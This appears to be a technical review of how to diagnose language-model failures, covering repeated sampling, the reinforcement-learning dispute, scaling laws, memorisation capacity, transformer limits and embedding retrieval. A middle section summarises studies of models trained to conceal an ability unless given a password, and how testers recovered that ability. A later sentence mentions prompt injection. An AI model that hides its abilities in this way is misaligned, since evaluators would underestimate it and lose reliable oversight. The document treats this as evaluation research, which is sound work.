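The method can fail even when a model has every skill a task needs. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems, counted the one that mentioned "sun" as better, and asked the model only which poem was better. It did no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter language model can surely recognize the word "sun", but it had no way to know that this was the criterion. It could probably have learned this from a few correctly labelled pairs. Wang and Heckel's test-time reinforcement learning alignment also trains a model on its own answers, but it includes one labelled example.

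### Sampling many answers

A tester can also look for a latent ability without any training, by having the model attempt each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail a single-attempt test, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

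More attempts also mean more lucky guesses. On a four-option test, 256 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. On the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, they would include it about 23% of the time. Testers therefore need to read the model's reasoning or use tasks that are hard to pass by luck, such as writing a program that must pass a series of tests.

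### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models by having them attempt problems, checking the final answers automatically and making the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* adds reasoning ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after this training.

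The trained models did better with only one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The original model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that one trained model solved.

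Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The same pattern appeared on programming tests, which a guess almost never passes. They also found that the original model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this is weaker evidence because they checked only two problems, with 16 solutions to each.

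They concluded that the trained models reasoned only in ways that the original models already could. By contrast, a model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, clearly beat its original version across the range of attempts, which suggests that it had learned something new. Similar models also kept their lead after equal practice in Wang and Heckel's comparison.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) argues in reply that more reliable steps can amount to a new ability. It considers a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model's chance of solving the problem is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. Raising each step's success rate to 70% increases that chance to $0.7^5$, or about 17%. The model now sometimes solves a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned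 any new kind of step.

They tested this on four invented algebraic systems, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They trained the models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. After training, the models could solve some chains that they had practically never solved before. Success on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The models got worse at some other problems.

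Part of this dispute is about how many attempts to allow. At a success rate of 0.24%, the original model would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, in which case Wang and colleagues would say it lacked the ability. With 1,000 attempts, it would succeed at least once about 91% of the time, and the ability would look latent. A report that a model can't solve a problem should therefore give the number of attempts.

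The other reply, from June 2026, explains why ordinary reinforcement learning makes little progress on the hardest problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, look at a common algorithm called GRPO, which compares the reward for each attempt, $r_i$, with the average for its group, $\bar r$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

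Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero, so every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what each model could solve. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models and three math tests, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

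This result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside information. It suggests that a few dozen examples can be enough to get reinforcement learning started on problems where it would otherwise stall. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do, which can make long problems practical to solve for the first time. New facts are more likely to come from outside examples. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained for much longer would overtake the original models, so their experiments are a poor guide to how much the leading models of late 2026 have gained from reinforcement learning.

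Repeated sampling is more informative for diagnosing a failure when at least one attempt succeeds. One sound solution in 256 attempts shows that the model has the capacity to solve that problem. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, its success rate is probably below about 2.3%, but it may still be able to do every step.

### Trying the methods on known hidden abilities

Researchers can check elicitation methods on models deliberately trained to hide an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the model's score with the password as the target.

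In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested more methods, including *activation steering*, which alters a network's internal signals while it runs. They also hid abilities in a second way, circuit-breaking, which was harder to undo.

| Method | How much it recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | In Greenblatt and colleagues' tests, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability on tasks with long answers. MMLU took a few hundred. Code criticism stayed well below the target. |
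| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's demonstrations | The models did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below the target. |
| Reinforcement learning | It recovered most of the ability at writing and criticizing code if the starting answers were good enough. It worked less well for math when the starting answers were very poor. |
| Prompting | Hofstätter and colleagues recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions with both kinds of model, but not on code with the circuit-broken one. |
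| Activation steering | It failed on multiple-choice questions. |
| Fine-tuning a circuit-broken model | It was the only method that recovered the ability to write code. |

The poor result for code criticism probably came from the demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers written by the strong version of the same model, fine-tuning came very close to the target on every task. A tester may therefore underestimate a model by training it on answers it can't easily imitate.

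Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password. They worked much less well when they came from a subject the researchers hadn't locked. For a natural failure, the demonstrations should therefore come from the kind of task the model fails.

The method of hiding an ability also affected how much data it took to recover. In a test with small networks, those that learned the password during original training needed two to four times as many examples as those that learned it later through fine-tuning. Recovering naturally latent abilities may take even more data, because most of the larger models were specifically trained to do the tasks well when given the password.

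## Separating the effects of model size and data in scaling curves

The tests described so far start from one trained model. A developer who can train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data can measure how much size and data each contribute to the error. Developers usually summarize the results with a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute.

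### The two-term scaling law

The most widely used formula comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $L_0$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term $A/N^\alpha$ is the *size deficit*, the extra loss a model of that size would have even with unlimited data. The term $B/D^\beta$ is the *data deficit*, which shrinks as training continues. This deficit combines what Bottou and Bousquet call estimation and optimization error, because a model that trains on fewer tokens also takes fewer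 training steps.

DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla show how model size and training data trade off. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU, the opposite of what one would predict from model size alone.

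The constants matter as much as the form of the equation. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got different constants, partly because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Putting the two models into both fits gives these deficits:

| Model | Fit | Size deficit | Data deficit |
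|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Original | 0.053 | 0.221 |
| Gopher | Replication | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla | Original | 0.085 | 0.142 |
| Chinchilla | Replication | 0.081 | 0.075 |

Under either fit, Gopher was mainly short of data. Chinchilla's data deficit is 1.7 times its size deficit in the original fit, but slightly smaller than its size deficit in the replication. The replication is more credible because it fits the data points better and implies that the best use of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with DeepMind's two other methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. The original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter.

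### How far more data can take a smaller model

Huang and colleagues' distinction between data scaling and model scaling rests on two curves. Let $L_C(N)$ be the loss of a model with $N$ parameters when its training is *compute-optimal*, meaning that no other split between size and data would give a lower loss for the same computing. Let $L_\infty(N)$ be the loss of a model that size after unlimited data from the same mixture. For a small model with $N_s$ parameters and a large one with $N_l$, Huang and colleagues define the large model's advantage as

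- learnable via data scaling if $L_C(N_s) > L_C(N_l)$ but $L_\infty(N_s) < L_C(N_l)$
- learnable via model scaling if $L_\infty(N_s) - L_C(N_l) > \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small margin.

The scaling law shows where one case gives way to the other. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so making a model 1% larger costs about as much as training it on 1% more tokens. At the best split, both changes must lower the loss by the same amount, which means

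$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The large model's data deficit is therefore $\alpha/\beta$ times its size deficit, and its two deficits add up to $(1+\alpha/\beta)\,A/N_l^{\alpha}$. A small model with unlimited data has only its size deficit, $A/N_s^{\alpha}$. It can match the large one if

$$\frac{N_l}{N_s} < \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ cancel, so the limit depends only on the exponents:

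| Exponents | α | β | Largest size ratio that data can make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 10.4 |
| The same fit before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 10.1 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 6.8 |
| As quoted by Huang and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.51 | 4.0 |

With the replication's exponents, a 10-billion-parameter model with unlimited data could match the total loss of a compute-optimal model with up to about 68 billion parameters. If the compute-optimal model is larger than that, its total loss stays lower no matter how much more of the same data the smaller model is trained on.

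The exponents that Huang and colleagues quote probably describe something else, because they resemble the rates at which the best model size and the best amount of data grow with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues put those rates at 0.46 and 0.54 by one method and 0.49 and 0.51 by another. Huang and colleagues also give $L_C$ its own exponent, 0.34, and base their argument on its being smaller than $\alpha$. Under the formula as written, the reducible parts of both curves fall with the same exponent, and the compute-optimal one is higher by a factor of $1+\alpha/\beta$. Their conclusion still holds, because any fixed factor gives a finite size ratio.

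The ratio is uncertain. Moving either of the replication's exponents by its standard error of 0.02 gives values between 6.3 and 7.4. Extrapolation is a larger problem, since nobody can train on unlimited data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for other constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. At larger scales, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between these fits. Some of that spread came from poor fitting, because the standard procedure's error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one differed by a factor of 75.

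The formula may also have the wrong shape. Adding the two deficits implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it helps large models more, and that the standard formula is least accurate when size and data are far out of balance. A small model with unlimited data is the extreme case of that imbalance. Their version raises the sum of the two deficits to a fitted power $k$, so the loss above the minimum becomes

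$$L - L_0 = \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}$$

This cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.17% to 0.70% on their own training runs, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on another set of runs. The condition for compute-optimal training is the same, and $k$ cancels from the comparison between models, so the size-ratio formula still applies. But the fitted exponents differ, and the loss no longer splits into one part due to size and another due to data.

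### Total loss and single tasks

Even an exact ratio would not show whether a small model can learn a particular task, because total loss averages over all text. Suppose one token in 4.2 million is the answer to a question with two possible answers. Guessing gives a loss of about 0.69 on that token, so learning the task perfectly would lower the average by less than 0.0000002. Chinchilla's size deficit is about half a million times larger than that. Two models can therefore have the same total loss while only one can do the task.

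To test their rule that a learner keeps the features with the highest utility, Huang and colleagues trained a simple network on 32 regression tasks at once. In each task, the network had to compute numbers from particular features of the input, and all tasks shared one layer with room for $N$ features. When each task had one feature, the rule implied that a network of width $N$ would learn the $N$ most common tasks and no others, and the trained networks came very close to this.

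More training on the same mixture did not help. Huang and colleagues extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, but on the tasks the network hadn't learned, it still did about as badly as if it had always predicted the average. Which features the network learned depended on more than task frequency. When the rarest tasks were also the most complex, some of their features had higher utility than the minor features of common tasks, and the network learned them first.

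### How small models forget rare tasks

To see why width matters, Huang and colleagues changed how examples of a rare task were spread through training. They withheld the examples for up to 1,280 steps and then presented the missed ones together, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but lost it before the next one, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

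A single neuron shared by a common and a rare task shows how this forgetting works. Let $\theta_0$ measure how far an example of the rare task has turned the neuron toward that task. After $G$ updates for the common task with learning rate $\eta$, what remains is approximately

$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, the neuron keeps 82% of the change after 100 updates but only 8% after 1,280. With two neurons, each can specialize in one task.

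Once a wider network has learned the common tasks, they also stop interfering with the rare one. Huang and colleagues prove that the common tasks' combined update is at most proportional to the square root of what the network has yet to learn about them, so reducing that remainder by a factor of 100 reduces the upper limit on the update by a factor of 10. A narrow network never has enough capacity to finish learning the common tasks, so their updates keep overwriting what it learns about the rare one.

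### Injecting rare tasks into language models

In their experiment with real language models, Huang and colleagues used OLMo models with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. The two invented tasks used 100 words, each with a secret value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model was given two words and had to predict a third that indicated whether the first had the lower value. For instance, "pony" stood for "true", so "address analyze pony" meant "address" had a lower value than "analyze". In the addition task, the model had to predict the word whose value was the sum of the two given words' values, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 99.

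Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, half of them reserved for testing. The researchers varied how often a task's examples appeared, from about a thousand in every training batch to one in every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a run of 50,000 batches contained about 5,000 examples, enough to show each training pair once.

The larger models learned the rarer tasks and also did better on pairs they had not seen, so they had not merely memorized the examples. The comparison task's loss was higher when 100 examples appeared in every hundredth batch than when one appeared in every batch, even though the total number of examples was the same.

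The researchers also looked for signs of interference inside the networks. For the neurons that mattered most to the comparison task, they calculated the direction in which training on that task would push the parameters. They compared this direction with the push from ordinary text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned about the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, and the overall direction of training varied widely from batch to batch.

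This is good evidence for interference, but it covers only two artificial tasks and models of up to 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues mainly varied the width of the networks, so the results may not hold for depth. They also present interference as one of several reasons larger models learn more, along with what a model can represent and how efficiently it uses data.

A general shortage of text probably does not explain the small models' failures. In the longest runs, the 20-million-parameter model trained on about 7,300 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

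### A larger model or a different mixture

These results make missing data and missing capacity harder to tell apart. In the regression experiments, even the narrow networks could learn any of the tasks individually, but they failed the rare ones because the mixture contained too little data for them. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, such a task needs a larger model, whereas under the counterfactual definition used earlier, the model lacked exposure, since a different mixture would have taught it the task. Which description is more useful depends on whether the developer can change the mixture. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be cheaper than building a larger model.

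A model can see a fact thousands of times and still not learn it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training tokens, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With the share at 20%, its accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers extended training until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

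Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocating limited capacity. A model minimizes its total loss by using each unit of capacity where it reduces loss the most. When biographies make up less than a certain share of the mixture, that capacity is better used on patterns in web text, however long training lasts. They found a similar threshold when they replaced the biographies with exercises on calculating the slope of a line.

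They also found that models could memorize more without extra parameters. When models trained on a random subset of the biographies, each remaining biography appeared more often, and the models memorized significantly more of them in total. Rewriting the facts more compactly had the same effect. Finding thousands of relevant documents in a corpus therefore rules out a simple shortage, but the data mixture may still be causing the failure.

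### How much a model can store

A model can also reach the limit of what it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate this limit at 2 bits per parameter, based on models of various sizes and designs trained only on invented biographies. The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store that much. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but they measured something different from Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings and calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode those strings using the trained model. The total saving stopped rising at a level that depended on the model's size, regardless of how many more strings they added. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so everything the models stored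 was memorization. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, by contrast, had to connect a name with a fact across many different sentences, and could then use the fact to answer questions.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for transformers that memorized random labels. No single figure applies to every task, but the 2-bit estimate is the most relevant to questions about facts.

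In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, each person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. Allen-Zhu and Li chose these at random, so a person's facts contain

$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47 \text{ bits}$$

The person's pronoun adds 1 bit, and recording which of the 160 million possible names are in use adds about 5. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store 200 million bits, or about 3.8 million people. If it fails on a set of 10 million people after thorough training, it almost certainly lacks capacity, but if it fails on 100,000, something other than capacity is the cause.

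By the same estimate, Gu's 70-million-parameter model could have stored 140 million bits if it had trained only on the biographies. If the 320,000 biographies also contained about 47 bits each, they came to about 15 million bits, or about a tenth of that, though the web text also took up some of the model's capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li also measured this competition. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures to each fact as they did without the junk. After 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Marking the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, reduced the 100-exposure loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Models of the same size therefore stored about ten times as much useful knowledge after a small change to the data.

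### Reading a plateau, a rise or a fall

The meaning of a plateau depends on whether the researcher was increasing data or model size. If loss stops falling as data grows, the model is near the limit for its size on that data mixture. If loss stops falling as model size grows, the models need more data. A curve can also flatten near the loss floor, $L_0$, where neither more data nor a larger model would help.

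Training settings can make a scaling curve misleading. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI concluded that with ten times as much computing, a model should be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the learning rate schedule, which Kaplan's group kept the same for every run. This made models look worse than necessary after short training, so the results understated how much could be achieved with less data. When Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, they found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

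A plateau in a task score is harder to interpret when it is at zero or at chance, because it is then only weak evidence that larger models will fail too. In Gu's experiments, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero as models grew, then rose above 60% once they passed a critical size. The smaller models' scores gave no sign of this rise.

When performance on a task rises steadily with model size, it may be only because larger models learn sooner. To check, a researcher can plot loss on the task against loss on ordinary text for models of several sizes. Huang and colleagues did this for the comparison task. When each batch held about 10 to 100 examples of the task, models of every size followed nearly the same curve, which suggests that the small ones were only slower. With one example per batch, the small models left the curve one by one and levelled off at different losses, while the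 larger ones kept improving. Longer training is a reasonable remedy in the first case, but in the second the developer needs a larger model or a training mixture with more examples of the task.

Neither missing data nor missing capacity explains scores that fall as models grow, because loss in the formula always decreases with size and data. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks where larger models score worse, found several causes. Some tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that a model may do instead of the intended one. Others include worked examples that suggest a misleading pattern. In both cases, larger models may do worse because they are better at picking up the wrong task.

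Many of these falls reverse in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance recovered in sufficiently large models on six of the contest's eleven tasks. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on every declining task. This suggests that the models often misunderstood the task, so a few-shot probe is a sensible next step when performance falls with size. But *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a test of prompt injection, in which text that a model should only process contains instructions, where performance first improved with size and then got worse. The paper predicts that such tasks will continue to show inverse scaling.

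### Why public model families are a poor comparison

All these readings assume that the models differ only in size or only in data, which is rarely true of public models. As Allen-Zhu and Li point out, if LLaMA-70B beats Mistral-7B, the reason could be its size, its training data or its design. Even comparing two sizes of the same design can mislead, because test scores don't rise in proportion to stored knowledge. LLaMA-70B scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge and LLaMA-7B scored 48.9%, but that doesn't mean the larger model can store only 30% more knowledge.

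In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the scores of 92 open models, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, on 12 tests. Compared with using only model size and data quantity, adding features such as the share of computer code in the training data reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the test. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the average error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. The results show that two models with the same size and number of training tokens can have predictably different scores. They don't show which feature caused the difference, because they are correlations among models that differ in many ways at once.

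Rare facts are a partial exception, because model size predicts accuracy on them well even across model families. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models from 19 developers on facts of varying obscurity. The logarithm of model size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although models have become much better at reasoning for their size. If better training data were the main factor, the newer models should have scored higher.

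Two features of the test weaken this conclusion. Li removed questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, so some of the link between score and size comes from how the questions were chosen. The questions also measure recall, and Calderon and colleagues found that models often store facts they can't recall directly. Despite the strong overall trend, estimating one model's size from its score could be off by a factor of three in either direction, so a few missed facts are weak evidence that a particular model is too small.

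## Limits set by the architecture

A proof about an architecture applies to every model with that architecture, whatever its training data, so it can establish missing capacity more firmly than any test score or scaling curve. But most of these proofs are about inputs of unlimited length, and they don't show where a particular model will fail.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In one pass it can therefore carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the prompt is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a formal version of this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They showed that if the number of bits in each internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, circuits in a class called TC<sup>0</sup> can compute anything the transformer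 can. These circuits have a fixed depth, and their number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. Each gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1.

One example task is to read a list of swaps among five objects and give their final order. Most specialists doubt that TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>, a class that contains it. If the two differ, no TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can solve this task for lists of every length, so every transformer covered by the theorem must get some list wrong when it answers in one pass.

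The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model must fail. A large enough network can handle any finite set of inputs by storing the answers, and this task doesn't require storing them. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million swaps. If each round took four layers, a transformer with 80 layers could finish in one pass. If a model that deep fails after 15 swaps, the cause is something other than too few layers.

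The theorem sets no limit for four objects, because TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can track them through any number of swaps, but real models still lose track of them. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how many swaps models could follow with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the number in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6.

Written reasoning helps because each token a model writes becomes input for the next pass, so later passes can build on earlier ones. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds. It adds little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can track any fixed set of states, such as the 120 possible orders of five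 objects. With a polynomial number of steps, a slightly idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, but training may never find that setting. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes an example from Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model has to find Stevie Wonder first and then his mother. Larger models have more layers, but they still tended to spend the first half of them on a single fact. If the first answer arrives too late, the model can't use it to find the second. Geva attributes the delay to training, which doesn't push the model to find the first fact in fewer layers.

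### Searching by vector: the LIMIT study

Many search systems turn each document and each query into a list of $d$ numbers, called a vector or an *embedding*. They return the $k$ documents whose vectors have the largest inner product with the query's vector. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked whether the number of dimensions, $d$, limits which sets of documents such a system can return. Their combination of a proof, a test without language and a fine-tuning run makes the study a useful example of how to diagnose a failure, although later work has overturned much of their diagnosis.

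The proof assumes that some query must be able to retrieve each possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$. It also requires every relevant document to score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every irrelevant one. The query vectors for two different sets must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit into $d$ dimensions. This gives

$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

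With a score gap of 0.2, embeddings need at least 425 dimensions to retrieve every possible set of 100 documents from a million, and at least 3,296 to retrieve every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings researchers use have about 4,096 dimensions.

To test the limit without language, Weller and colleagues dropped the encoder, the network that turns text into vectors, and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers. They set $k$ to 2 and added documents until the optimization could no longer find vectors that worked. The number of documents it could handle grew roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions. Extrapolating this growth to larger vectors gives an estimated maximum of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

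The LIMIT dataset contains 50,000 invented profiles that list what each person likes. It has 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?", and exactly two profiles answer each one. The answers always come from the same 46 profiles, which form 1,035 possible pairs. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in a single prompt, answered every question correctly.

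To test whether the models were just unfamiliar with such profiles, Weller and colleagues fine-tuned one on similar questions about other attributes. Its recall@10 rose from near zero to at most 2.8%. When they fine-tuned it on the test questions, its recall@10 exceeded 98%. They concluded that unfamiliarity was not the cause and that dimension fundamentally limits single-vector models. They also noted that 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 profiles when they optimized the vectors directly, so real models must have other weaknesses.

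The bound on dimension can't explain the failure on LIMIT. For 1,035 pairs and a score gap of 0.2, the formula requires only three dimensions, and the models had up to 4,096. LIMIT has about 1,850 attributes, so the largest models had enough dimensions to give each attribute its own. This would solve the test perfectly, because a profile would score above zero only if it contained the attribute in the question.

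Even five dimensions are enough to separate the right answers from the wrong ones, as S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) show in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*. They number the profiles and represent profile $j$ by the five values $1, j, j^2, j^3, j^4$. For each question, they choose a polynomial of degree four or less that is positive at the two correct profiles and negative at all the others. Its five coefficients form the query vector, so the inner product with profile $j$ is the value of the polynomial at $j$. In general, when each query has $k$ correct documents, $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for any number of documents. Wang, Yin and colleagues likewise prove in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* that the number of dimensions needed depends on $k$ and not on the number of documents.

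Such vectors may be useless in practice, because the gaps between scores can be tiny. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) guarantee a margin in five dimensions that works out to only about $10^{-8}$ for 46 documents. But they also prove that the number of dimensions needed to come close to the largest possible margin grows only logarithmically with the number of documents.

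They also repeated the direct optimization with a different loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and found working vectors in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The cubic curve therefore reflected the loss function that Weller and colleagues used more than any limit on what vectors can represent. Direct optimization proves that suitable vectors exist when it succeeds, but a failure may be due to the optimization method.

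Another reply concerns the fine-tuning run. S and colleagues fine-tuned a different model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and recall@10 rose from about 1% to 40%. They concluded that unfamiliarity was a major cause after all. Part of the gain may have come from a shortcut, however. A model can learn that the answers always come from the same 46 profiles and rank those first. The last row below shows the recall expected from putting the 46 profiles at the top in random order:

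| Training data | Recall@2 | Recall@10 | Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Questions about other attributes, same profiles | 12.5% | 39.7% | 100% |
| 800 of the LIMIT questions, tested on the other 200 | 4.8% | 18.0% | 100% |
| The LIMIT questions, with new profiles | 18.8% | 38.9% | 73.9% |
| Random order within the 46 profiles | 4.3% | 21.7% | 100% |

The model trained on 800 of the questions did about as well as random ordering, so it may have learned little except which profiles to prefer. The model trained on new profiles can't have memorized the 46 test profiles, so it must have learned something about the attributes, although it had practised on the test questions. Unfamiliarity was probably part of the problem, but a smaller part than the jump to 40% suggests. Fine-tuning on LIMIT also lowered the model's recall@100 on MS MARCO, a standard search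 test, from 63% to 38%.

Weller and colleagues also found that models did better on LIMIT when their embeddings had more dimensions. This is weak evidence for a hard limit, because Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, found that performance also kept improving with more dimensions, with diminishing returns, on tasks that resembled the training data.

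### Solutions that training doesn't find

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (October 2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues separated what a search system's vectors allow from what its encoder learns. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate a good vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these query vectors achieved recall of at least 95%. Trained encoders rarely exceeded 50% on new queries and often stayed below 25%.

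On LIMIT, a fine-tuned version of the single-vector model Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered every training query perfectly but reached a recall of only 6.8% on new ones. A multi-vector model, which keeps a separate vector for each token, reached 99.8% on new queries after training on the same data. The single-vector design can represent a solution to LIMIT, but it makes a general solution much harder to learn. A different training method might still produce one, and Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend partly on how they fine-tuned the models.

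They also prove that a task can be easy to represent but extremely hard to learn. In their artificial search task, each document has a code of zeros and ones. Each digit of the correct document's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from a hidden list. A small network with one hidden layer can compute this perfectly. But a learner that sees only averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to do better than guessing. Under certain conditions, this limit also applies to ordinary training on batches of examples.

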